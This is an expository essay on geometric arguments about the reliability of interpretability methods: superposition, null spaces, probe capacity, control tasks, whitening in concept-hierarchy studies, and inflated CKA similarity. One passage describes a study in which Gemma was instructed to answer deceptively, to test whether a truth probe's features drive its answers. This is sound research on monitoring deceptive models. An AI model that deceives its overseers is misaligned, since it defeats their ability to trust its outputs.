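# What geometric arguments can establish in advance about the reliability of interpretability methods

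## Interpretability methods and the geometry they rely on

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers (called parameters or weights) that determine how the network turns an input into an output, so the people who build a large language model do not know beforehand which part does what. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as one main way to find out. A researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

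Researchers usually discover the weaknesses of interpretability methods by trying them on trained networks. Some weaknesses can be deduced much earlier from the number of dimensions, the shapes of the weight matrices, and the ability of a large network to do the same thing in several ways.

### What the methods work on

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a series of vectors at each token's position. An *activation* is the vector at one place in the network for one input. When the small version of GPT-2 processes "The Colosseum is in", its activation at "in" between any two layers is a list of 768 numbers.

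GPT-2 is a transformer, the usual design for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of a *residual stream*, a vector at each position that every component reads from and adds its result to. The stream does no processing itself. For example, an early layer might add the information that the sentence is about a landmark, and a much later layer might read it.

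The components are attention heads and MLP layers. An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. An *MLP layer* works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger number of neurons, applies a non-linear function (often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged), and projects the result back to the width of the stream. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a toy example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next MLP layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Researchers call such a subset of components, with the connections between them, a *circuit*.

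A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so much research looks instead for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents, and takes them to be directions in the space of activations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network. Subtracting the activation for a ball from the activation for a pink ball leaves approximately a direction for pink, and adding that direction to the activation for an elephant gives roughly the activation for a pink elephant. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the general claim that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites known exceptions, such as quantities that vary along curves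 and concepts that take up several dimensions. Researchers compare two directions by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite ones.

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. For example, a researcher might set a head's output to zero and check whether the model still completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *Activation patching* copies chosen activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example stores the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the stored activations in place of the original. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards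 "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and call for a place, so the swap preserves those properties, whereas an ablation might disturb them too. If the answer does not move, researchers usually infer that the relevant information lay elsewhere, an inference that *PatchLens* (2026) gives in its explanation for non-experts.

### Arguments made in advance

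"In advance" means without inspecting trained weights. An argument made in advance can start from the number of dimensions, the architecture (which components feed into which, and the shapes of the matrices connecting them) or counting. For example, it can use the width of an MLP layer, which designers choose before training, but not the average angle between GPT-2's token vectors, which someone has to measure in the trained model.

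Geometric arguments can establish that an error is *possible*, that it is *typical*, or what its *predicted size* is. Suppose a researcher treats two directions as related whenever their cosine similarity exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. Two unrelated directions can pass this test by chance, so an error is possible, which is a reason to check for errors but not yet to expect them. In 64 dimensions, a common size for the space in which one attention head works, about seven in ten randomly drawn pairs pass, so the error is typical and a pass is no evidence of a relation. Predicting the size of the error is more useful still. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have similarities of around 0.125 in absolute value, and a researcher can compare a measured similarity with that figure. The figure is a *null baseline*, the score a method gives when the thing it should detect is absent by construction.

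The claims about typical errors and their size depend on an assumption about what "random" means. Training does not pick directions at random, so these claims apply to a trained network only to the extent that the assumption does. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about geometric bounds, which limit the arrangements a network can use but do not predict which of them training selects.

### Nearly orthogonal directions and superposition

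The figure of 0.125 is the typical size of the cosine similarity between two random vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions. Rotating the whole space changes no angles, so in d dimensions we can assume the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The similarity is therefore typically around 1/√d in size, and is as often negative as positive. This gives 0.125 for 64 dimensions, 0.036 for the 768 of small GPT-2, and 0.016 for the 4,096 of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA.

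Similarities well above this level are very rare. The unit vectors whose similarity with a given vector is at least ε form a cap on the sphere, and Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, proves that this cap covers at most exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. The cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid unit ball that lies in the cone beneath the cap. When ε is not too large, that cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1−ε²), whose volume is (1−ε²)^(d/2) times that of the unit ball, which is at most exp(−dε²/2) times. The vectors with similarity −ε or below form an equal cap on the opposite side, so the chance that two random vectors have a similarity of size ε or more is at most 2exp(−dε²/2).

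N random vectors form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with a similarity of size ε or more is at most N(N−1)exp(−dε²/2). This number is below 1 as long as N does not exceed exp(dε²/4), so at least some draws contain no such pair. Any one of those draws is a set of N nearly orthogonal directions. A d-dimensional space therefore has room for at least exp(dε²/4) nearly orthogonal directions, rounded down. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions, with every pair at an angle between 84 and 96 degrees, whereas at most 4,096 directions can be exactly orthogonal.

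This shows that a set of 28,000 vectors is possible. For 2,800 vectors, the same calculation gives at most a 1 in 100 chance of any bad pair, so a random set of that size is usually nearly orthogonal. *Why Neural Networks Work* (2022) reviews the general result that exponentially large random sets in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

Because the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, it is enormous for wide networks and useless for narrow ones. At ε = 0.1, it gives about 22 trillion directions for the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. For 768 dimensions it gives only 6, which shows that the bound is weak there, since a space of 768 dimensions contains 768 exactly orthogonal directions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) notes that standard results of this type give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, and that a space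 of 768 dimensions has room for many more than 768 nearly orthogonal directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, since a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works out a case with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when two neighbours are fully active and the rest are inactive, a reading of either one gives 1.31 instead of 1.

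In 4,096 dimensions the interference is milder. Twenty other active features with random directions disturb a reading by about √(20/4,096), or 0.07, because their contributions partly cancel. If all twenty had a similarity of 0.1 and their contributions had the same sign, the disturbance would be 2, twice the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that few features are active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

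How well a feature can be recovered also depends on how one reads it. In the smallest example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. Applying a ReLU to the value along that dimension recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to the negative of that value recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel. If each is present on one input in 100, independently of the other, both are present on one input in 10,000. A purely linear reading accounts for no more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

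Some overlap between directions is unavoidable, however the model is trained. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues also review, implies that among N unit directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least √((N−d)/(d(N−1))). This holds whether or not the directions are random. For 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.014.

Only measurement can show whether real networks spread their directions this evenly, and the results depend on what is measured. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that overlaps among strongly represented features shrink as 1/√d under strong superposition. Luisto, however, measured the vectors with which tokens enter the stream in small GPT-2 and found an average cosine similarity of 0.27. Random vectors would average zero, with a spread of 0.036.

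### Null spaces

Nearly orthogonal directions interfere a little, while some directions have no effect at all. When a matrix maps a large space to a smaller one, it sends some directions to zero, and these make up its *null space*. Moving an activation along them does not change the matrix's output or anything computed from that output. As a simple example, suppose the activations of two neurons are added to produce a single output number. Raising one activation by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output the same.

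The shape of a matrix sets the minimum size of its null space. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary, so a matrix with m inputs and d outputs has rank at most d. The rank and the dimension of the null space add up to m, so the null space has at least m − d dimensions. As Elhage and colleagues note, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. For a stream of 768 dimensions, that means 3,072 neurons, and the matrix from the neurons back to the stream has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. Training can make the null space larger than this minimum but not smaller. By the same symmetry that gave 1/√d, a random direction among the neurons has on average at least three quarters of its squared length in the null space.

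A direction in the null space can still carry information. For example, the activation along it might rise whenever the text is in French, even though the rise cannot affect anything after the matrix. A method that uses only activations cannot distinguish such a direction from one that affects the output. The same problem underlies what researchers call illusory subspaces in activation patching.

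However, a null space belongs to a single matrix, so whether a direction in it can affect the rest of the network depends on the architecture. The neurons of an MLP layer affect the rest of the network only through the layer's output matrix, so a direction in that matrix's null space has no effect. But many heads and layers read from the residual stream. If the stream has 768 dimensions, the value matrix of a 64-dimensional attention head has a null space of at least 704 dimensions, and other heads and layers may well read from those.

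### Many parameter settings for one behaviour

The weights have a comparable freedom. A network is *overparameterized* when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, and the number it needs can be small. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 2,100 parameters.

Two neurons are enough to show what the surplus allows. Let a network take a single number x, pass it to two ReLU neurons through positive weights w₁ and w₂, and add up their activations with outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. Both neurons switch on for the same inputs, namely the positive ones, and the output is (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) times ReLU(x). Only the sum in brackets matters. With both incoming weights at 1, every pair of outgoing weights that adds up to 3 gives the same function, but zero-ablating the first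 neuron has a different effect in each case:

| Outgoing weights v₁, v₂ | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 without the first neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10, −7 | 3 | −7 |

Each ablation result is correct for its own network. But the role of one part of a network cannot be inferred from the network's behaviour, since the first neuron has a different role in each of four networks that behave identically on every input.

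Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list neurons that fire on the same inputs as one source of this freedom. For simple cases, they suggest using an effective number of parameters, which is the total minus the number that can vary without consequence. The example has four weights and one condition on them, so it has one effective parameter. Attention heads have the same kind of freedom. Two matrices determine what a head reads and writes, but only their product affects the output, so many pairs of matrices describe the same head. Levine adds a looser case, in which different parameter settings give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on other inputs. Counting parameters shows that such alternatives exist, but not which of them training reaches.

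One alternative is a network with *redundancy*, in which several components or directions could each do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, disabling A changes nothing, even though the network was using A. Backup attention heads are an example from real transformers. If patching one component or direction leaves the answer unchanged, the information may still have been there as well as elsewhere.

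*Spare capacity* consists of directions or components that the network does not use in normal operation but that can carry information or affect the output. For example, the neuron with outgoing weight 0 in the table has a value that depends on x but does not affect the result. A neuron that is inactive on all ordinary inputs but has a large outgoing weight would change the output if an experimenter activated it. Redundant parts differ from spare capacity because the network may use all of them all the time.

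Dimension counts alone are not enough to determine how much spare capacity a residual stream has. Elhage and colleagues found that the vectors for input and output tokens occupy a fairly small fraction of its dimensions, leaving most of them free for other layers. They also expected heavy demand for these free dimensions, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

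## Linear probes and concept directions that high dimension produces by itself

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, a researcher collects activations for many words, labels each one as noun or verb, and fits the probe to the labels. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation and a vector of learned weights, and predicts "noun" if the result is positive. It divides the activation space along a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. Hyperplanes in a high-dimensional space can fit a great many labellings, including meaningless ones, so a probe's high accuracy may not show that the model represents the property, though researchers often take it as evidence.

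### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover counted them in 1965. With two labels, N points have 2^N possible labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, which here means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Cover's function-counting theorem gives the number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin separates:

L(N, d) = 2 · Σ (k = 0 to d−1) C(N−1, k)

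Here C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16. If the points lie at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees around the origin, a line through the origin can cut this row of points at most once, so + + − − is separable and + − + − is not. The labels either stay the same along the row or change at one of three places, which gives four patterns, and swapping the signs gives four more.

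The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both labels exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. Moving an old point along the new point's direction doesn't change its side of such a hyperplane, so there are L(N, d−1) such labellings, the same count as for N points in d−1 dimensions. Therefore L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and the formula follows from L(1, d) = L(N, 1) = 2.

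When N is at most d, the sum includes every possible k and equals 2^(N−1), so all 2^N labellings are separable. When N is 2d, exactly half are. Activations in Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,048 dimensions, so a linear probe on them can fit any labelling of 2,048 examples and half of all labellings of 4,096. The share then falls quickly, to about one in 1,000 for 4,300 examples.

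This count requires only general position, whereas the typical size of a cosine similarity depends on the directions being random. If activations occupy only part of the space, the effective d is smaller.

The theorem concerns the examples used to fit the probe. If every example has its own arbitrary label, a probe that fits them perfectly still does no better than chance on new examples, so testing on new examples reveals the overfitting. But the same words recur across sentences, so if a label depends only on the word, a probe can memorize each word's label and score well on new sentences. The relevant N is then closer to the number of distinct words than to the number of examples.

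### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes memorize in this way. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word had from its vector in ELMo, an early language model whose word vectors depend on context. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by learning each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

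| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. The large non-linear probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but over 21 points higher on the control task. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the non-linear probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Using a smaller hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain probes at the time, did not.

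The control also changed which ELMo layer appeared to represent parts of speech better. The probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than the probe on the second (97.2% to 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this control task. In the task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either, so the best model for the task only memorizes each word's label. Selectivity therefore measures only how easily a probe exploits word identity, and a probe might exploit something else.

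Later work has adapted the control to test for the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B (chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1).

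### Information that a probe finds but the model does not use

A selective probe still shows only that the information is present. The probe reads only activations, so its direction may lie in the null space of the layers that follow. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even where later layers could read the information, they may never use it. We can infer both possibilities from how probes work, without any measurement, but not how often they occur.

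Measuring a property's importance to the model requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a method by Elazar and colleagues that finds the directions a probe uses, removes them from the activations, and measures how much the model's performance changes. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not correlate with the property's importance to the model.

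In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements True or False, and examined an existing truth probe at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, supplied 16,384 candidate features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked these features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's preference for True over False was to them. The top 100 of each ranking shared only 12 features, though this is more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

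They then ablated sets of features of equal size. Ablating features that ranked high in both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe's output, however, shifted more when they ablated the probe-only features (24%) than when they ablated the shared ones (5%).

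This result is partly circular, because the shared features were the ones with a high measured sensitivity. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. The probe-only features still mattered several times more than random ones. So the experiment supports the modest claim that the weights of a working probe are a poor guide to which features drive the answer.

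Probing and intervention agree more closely in some models than in others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text, and finds informative probes in both. Intervening on a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and intervening on 16 directions mainly disturbed the controls. The paper's explanation is that the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities, so a failed intervention does not prove that the information is unused.

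### Orthogonal hierarchies and polytopes

Some geometric claims concern the angles between many concept directions, not just a single probe. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) reported a simple arrangement of these directions in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

They studied the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final activation with an *unembedding vector* for each token. A larger dot product makes the token more probable. They represented a concept such as "animal" by the set of tokens for animals, and took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

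Park and colleagues define a good vector for "animal" as one that makes animal words more probable when added to the final activation, but does not change the odds between mammals and birds. If perfect vectors like this exist, some pairs must be orthogonal. For example, the vector for "animal" must be orthogonal to the difference "mammal" minus "animal". Adding that difference turns other animals into mammals, which making a word more animal-like should not do. Park and colleagues also represented a category by a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors for the category's members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish.

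All the angles are measured after a transformation called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, and E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance of these vectors over the vocabulary. Whitening subtracts the mean from each vector, then rescales the space so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, so they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity falls to 0.

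In larger spaces, too, whitening reduces the weight of the directions in which the vectors vary most. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) calculates this for image encoders. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the leading 95 of 768 directions carry about two thirds of the vectors' squared length before whitening and 12% (95/768) afterwards.

Whitening the unembedding vectors, or applying any other invertible linear transformation to them, does not change the language model's output if the final activation is transformed to compensate. The model's output probabilities therefore do not determine the angles between these vectors, and a researcher who measures the angles has to justify the choice of transformation. Park and colleagues chose whitening to estimate a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are orthogonal.

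### The argument from high dimension

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replied that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost all vectors nearly orthogonal, so the same results would appear for meaningless concepts. Their proof has two cases.

When there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. With six such vectors of length 1, a to f, we can invent a parent concept {a, b, c} with a child concept {a}. If we represent each concept by the average of its tokens, the parent is p = (a + b + c)/3. Then p·a and p·p are both 1/3, so p·(a − p) = 0, as the theory requires. The same holds for any nested sets of tokens, whatever they mean. Subtracting the average token first, as Park and colleagues do, makes the six vectors slightly anti-correlated, but it lowers p·a and p·p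 equally, so the result is still 0.

In the other case, which fits the published experiment, there are more tokens than dimensions. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. Whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal, so Golechha and colleagues appeal to the near-orthogonality of random vectors, which have a typical similarity of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022.

Whitening guarantees a version of this without any randomness. When the covariance is the identity, the squared dot products average exactly d over all pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, and the squared lengths also average d. If the lengths are equal, the mean squared similarity between different tokens is almost exactly 1/d. But this constrains only the average over about 33 billion pairs, so "cat" and "dog" can still have a similarity far above 0.022.

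The second case also needs more than near-orthogonality. If the concept vectors themselves were unrelated and equally long, the relations that Park and colleagues derived would come out as follows:

| Relation that should have cosine 0 | Cosine for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|
| animal and (mammal − animal) | −0.71 |
| animal and (mammal − bird) | 0 |
| (animal − plant) and (mammal − bird) | 0 |
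| (animal − organism) and (mammal − animal) | −0.5 |

High dimension alone explains the two middle rows, so a value near zero in those rows is not evidence of a hierarchy. The first and last rows have the same vector on both sides, and high dimension alone does not explain them. For these, the argument also needs the child's tokens to be a subset of the parent's, as in the six-token example.

Golechha and colleagues tested their argument on word lists that should not show a hierarchy. They ran the original analysis on emotion words, including the opposites joy and sadness, and on categories of random words. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as if the model were untrained. In each case the plots looked much like the published ones, with orthogonal directions for the supposed hierarchies and polytopes for the supposed categories.

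The objection is decisive for polytopes. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. We therefore learn nothing about the model from finding that the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron.

### The reply and the added baselines

Park replied publicly and conceded that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines", but disputed the test on opposites because the plot had never included an estimated vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy", close to the 0.71 expected if the sadness and joy vectors were unrelated. However, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, ten times the typical random similarity, so whitening had not made these two concepts orthogonal.

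The revised paper adds three comparisons for the relation between a parent and "child minus parent". When Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random concept, the cosine moved far from zero, as expected from the table above. When they instead shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the cosine stayed near zero. Shuffling destroys all meaning but keeps the child's tokens inside the parent's, so the second result confirms an important part of the criticism. They also prove in an appendix that nested sets of random vectors give a cosine near zero.

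In the third comparison, Park and colleagues broke the nesting by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of the tokens, which left many of the child's sampled tokens out of the parent's sample. The cosines stayed near zero for the original vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

The same arithmetic as before predicts that figure. Suppose the parent has N tokens with orthogonal vectors of length 1. The average of 0.7N of these vectors has a squared length of 1/(0.7N), but its dot product with the child's average is only 1/N on average, so the parent average's dot product with "child minus parent" is negative. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many tokens as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Real concepts don't show this drop because their words, such as words for animals, have something in common that hardly depends on which ones we sample.

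Two other results in the revised paper support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues estimated concept vectors from 70% of the words and tested them on the remaining 30%. Members of a concept should score 1 and other words 0. The unseen members scored close to 1 in the original model and close to 0 after shuffling. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird had similar vectors in the original model and nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling. Neither nesting nor high dimension accounts for these differences.

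The evidence from interventions is weaker than it looks. Adding the direction from plant to animal changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1, and the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. But whitening gives the tokens a variance of 1 in every direction, so the log-odds between any two unrelated words would change by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

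The large effect on the target is also hard to interpret, because Park and colleagues estimated these directions from the same words on which they measured the effect. The smallest set of words they allowed was 50. If we took two sets of 50 random vectors, each with 2,048 coordinates of unit variance, the difference between their averages would have a squared length of about 2 × 2,048/50, or 82. Along that direction, members of the two sets would differ by about √82, or 9, on average. The three effects in the paper are 5.1, 9.8 and 14.4. Larger sets would give a lower baseline, but without held-out words we cannot tell from the table how much of each effect comes from meaning.

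On the polytopes, Park replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length as well as a direction. This leads to a testable prediction, that the words in each category cluster tightly at that category's corner of the polytope. Park acknowledged that in practice the words are slightly dispersed. The revised paper has no random baseline for how tight the clusters should be.

The result also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues only centred the unembedding vectors, the parent's vector was no longer orthogonal to "child minus parent". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some practical support for whitening, reporting that unwhitened unembedding vectors yielded no meaningful features. However, Park and colleagues can apply their whitening only at the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language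 Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method also requires single-token concepts, which rules out an example like Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

If the hierarchy in the unembedding vectors is real, it may come from the statistics of text rather than from the model's need for it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains it by which words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart found that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, with the association falling roughly exponentially with distance. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, builds its vectors from the main patterns in such co-occurrences. In a symmetrical hierarchy, swapping two sibling branches changes no distances, and Nava and Wyart prove that the main patterns therefore separate broad branches before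 finer ones, such as animals from plants before birds from fish.

They found this order in word2vec and Gemma-2B, and it matched the theory much better than when they shuffled the words. They then repeated Park and colleagues' test, with the 70% samples, on vectors computed only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The parent vectors were again nearly orthogonal to "child minus parent", and random parents again were not. Those vectors come from a formula for word statistics and involve no language model, so the near-orthogonality in Gemma is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

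## Similarity scores between networks that rise with width and depth

High dimension can also make two whole networks look alike. Researchers compare networks to see whether they represent the same inputs in the same way, partly because findings about one network might then carry over to another. The networks may differ in width, and two training runs of the same design may put the same feature in different neurons, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead of individual activations. For example, they check whether a photo of a cat is closer to a photo of a dog than to a photo of a bridge in both networks.

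### Two measures and a hypothesis

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from the activations of both networks on the same n inputs. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activation and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. An equivalent formula is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

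Here X and Y are the centred activations of the first and second networks, with one row per input. X has d_x columns and Y has d_y, one per neuron, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing XᵀY by n−1 gives the *cross-covariance*, which has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each network.

The *mutual nearest neighbour* score is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks share, averaged over all inputs. If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, that input scores 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give images to the vision model and their captions to the language model.

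Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, the hypothesis raised hopes that advanced systems would become easier to compare, combine or align.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, and they left open whether that is a lot. They had first tried CKA but found only "a very weak trend".

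### The scores of unrelated networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

For width, suppose that the two networks' activations are independent and whitened, so that the neurons within each network are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A neuron's centred values over n inputs add up to zero, so they form a vector in a space of n−1 dimensions. Two unrelated neurons then have an average squared cosine similarity of 1/(n−1), by the same argument that gave 1/d for random directions. Because the variances are 1, this is also the expected square of their covariance. The cross-covariance has d_x·d_y entries, so its expected sum of squares is

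d_x·d_y / (n−1)

For 1,024 inputs and two networks of width 4,096, this is 16,400, although the true covariances are all zero.

CKA divides this quantity by a measure of how each network varies with itself. In a network of width d, the d variances each contribute about 1 to the sum of squares, and the covariances between different neurons contribute about d²/(n−1) in total. For two networks of equal width, the ratio is about d/(d+n−1), the formula on the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. This is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n, and it approaches 1 as the width grows. With n = 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks score about 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Researchers can predict the size of this error before an experiment because they already know the width and the number of inputs.

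The prediction depends on the assumption that the data are whitened. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one network's inputs are randomly shuffled, the average score is exactly √(r_x·r_y)/(n−1), where r_x and r_y are the two networks' effective dimensions on those inputs. If a network of width 4,096 varies equally in only 50 directions, its effective dimension is 50, and the baseline for two such networks is 0.05 instead of 0.80. The width of a real network therefore indicates how bad the problem could be, but finding out how bad it is requires measurement.

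The inflation also occurs when the networks are really related. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks whose corresponding neurons have a correlation of ρ, which gives a true CKA of ρ². If the correlation is 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25, but the CKA measured on a fixed set of inputs approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

The neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If the networks are unrelated and there are n inputs, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n−1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, at any width. Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, about 16 times the expected score.

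Depth matters because researchers usually score all M pairs of layers and report the highest score, since nobody knows beforehand which layers of the two networks correspond. Suppose each chance score exceeds the mean μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. Then the probability that at least one of the M scores does so is at most M exp(−t²/2σ²). This bound is below 1 only when t exceeds σ√(2 log M), and the expected maximum is at most μ plus a constant times σ√(log M).

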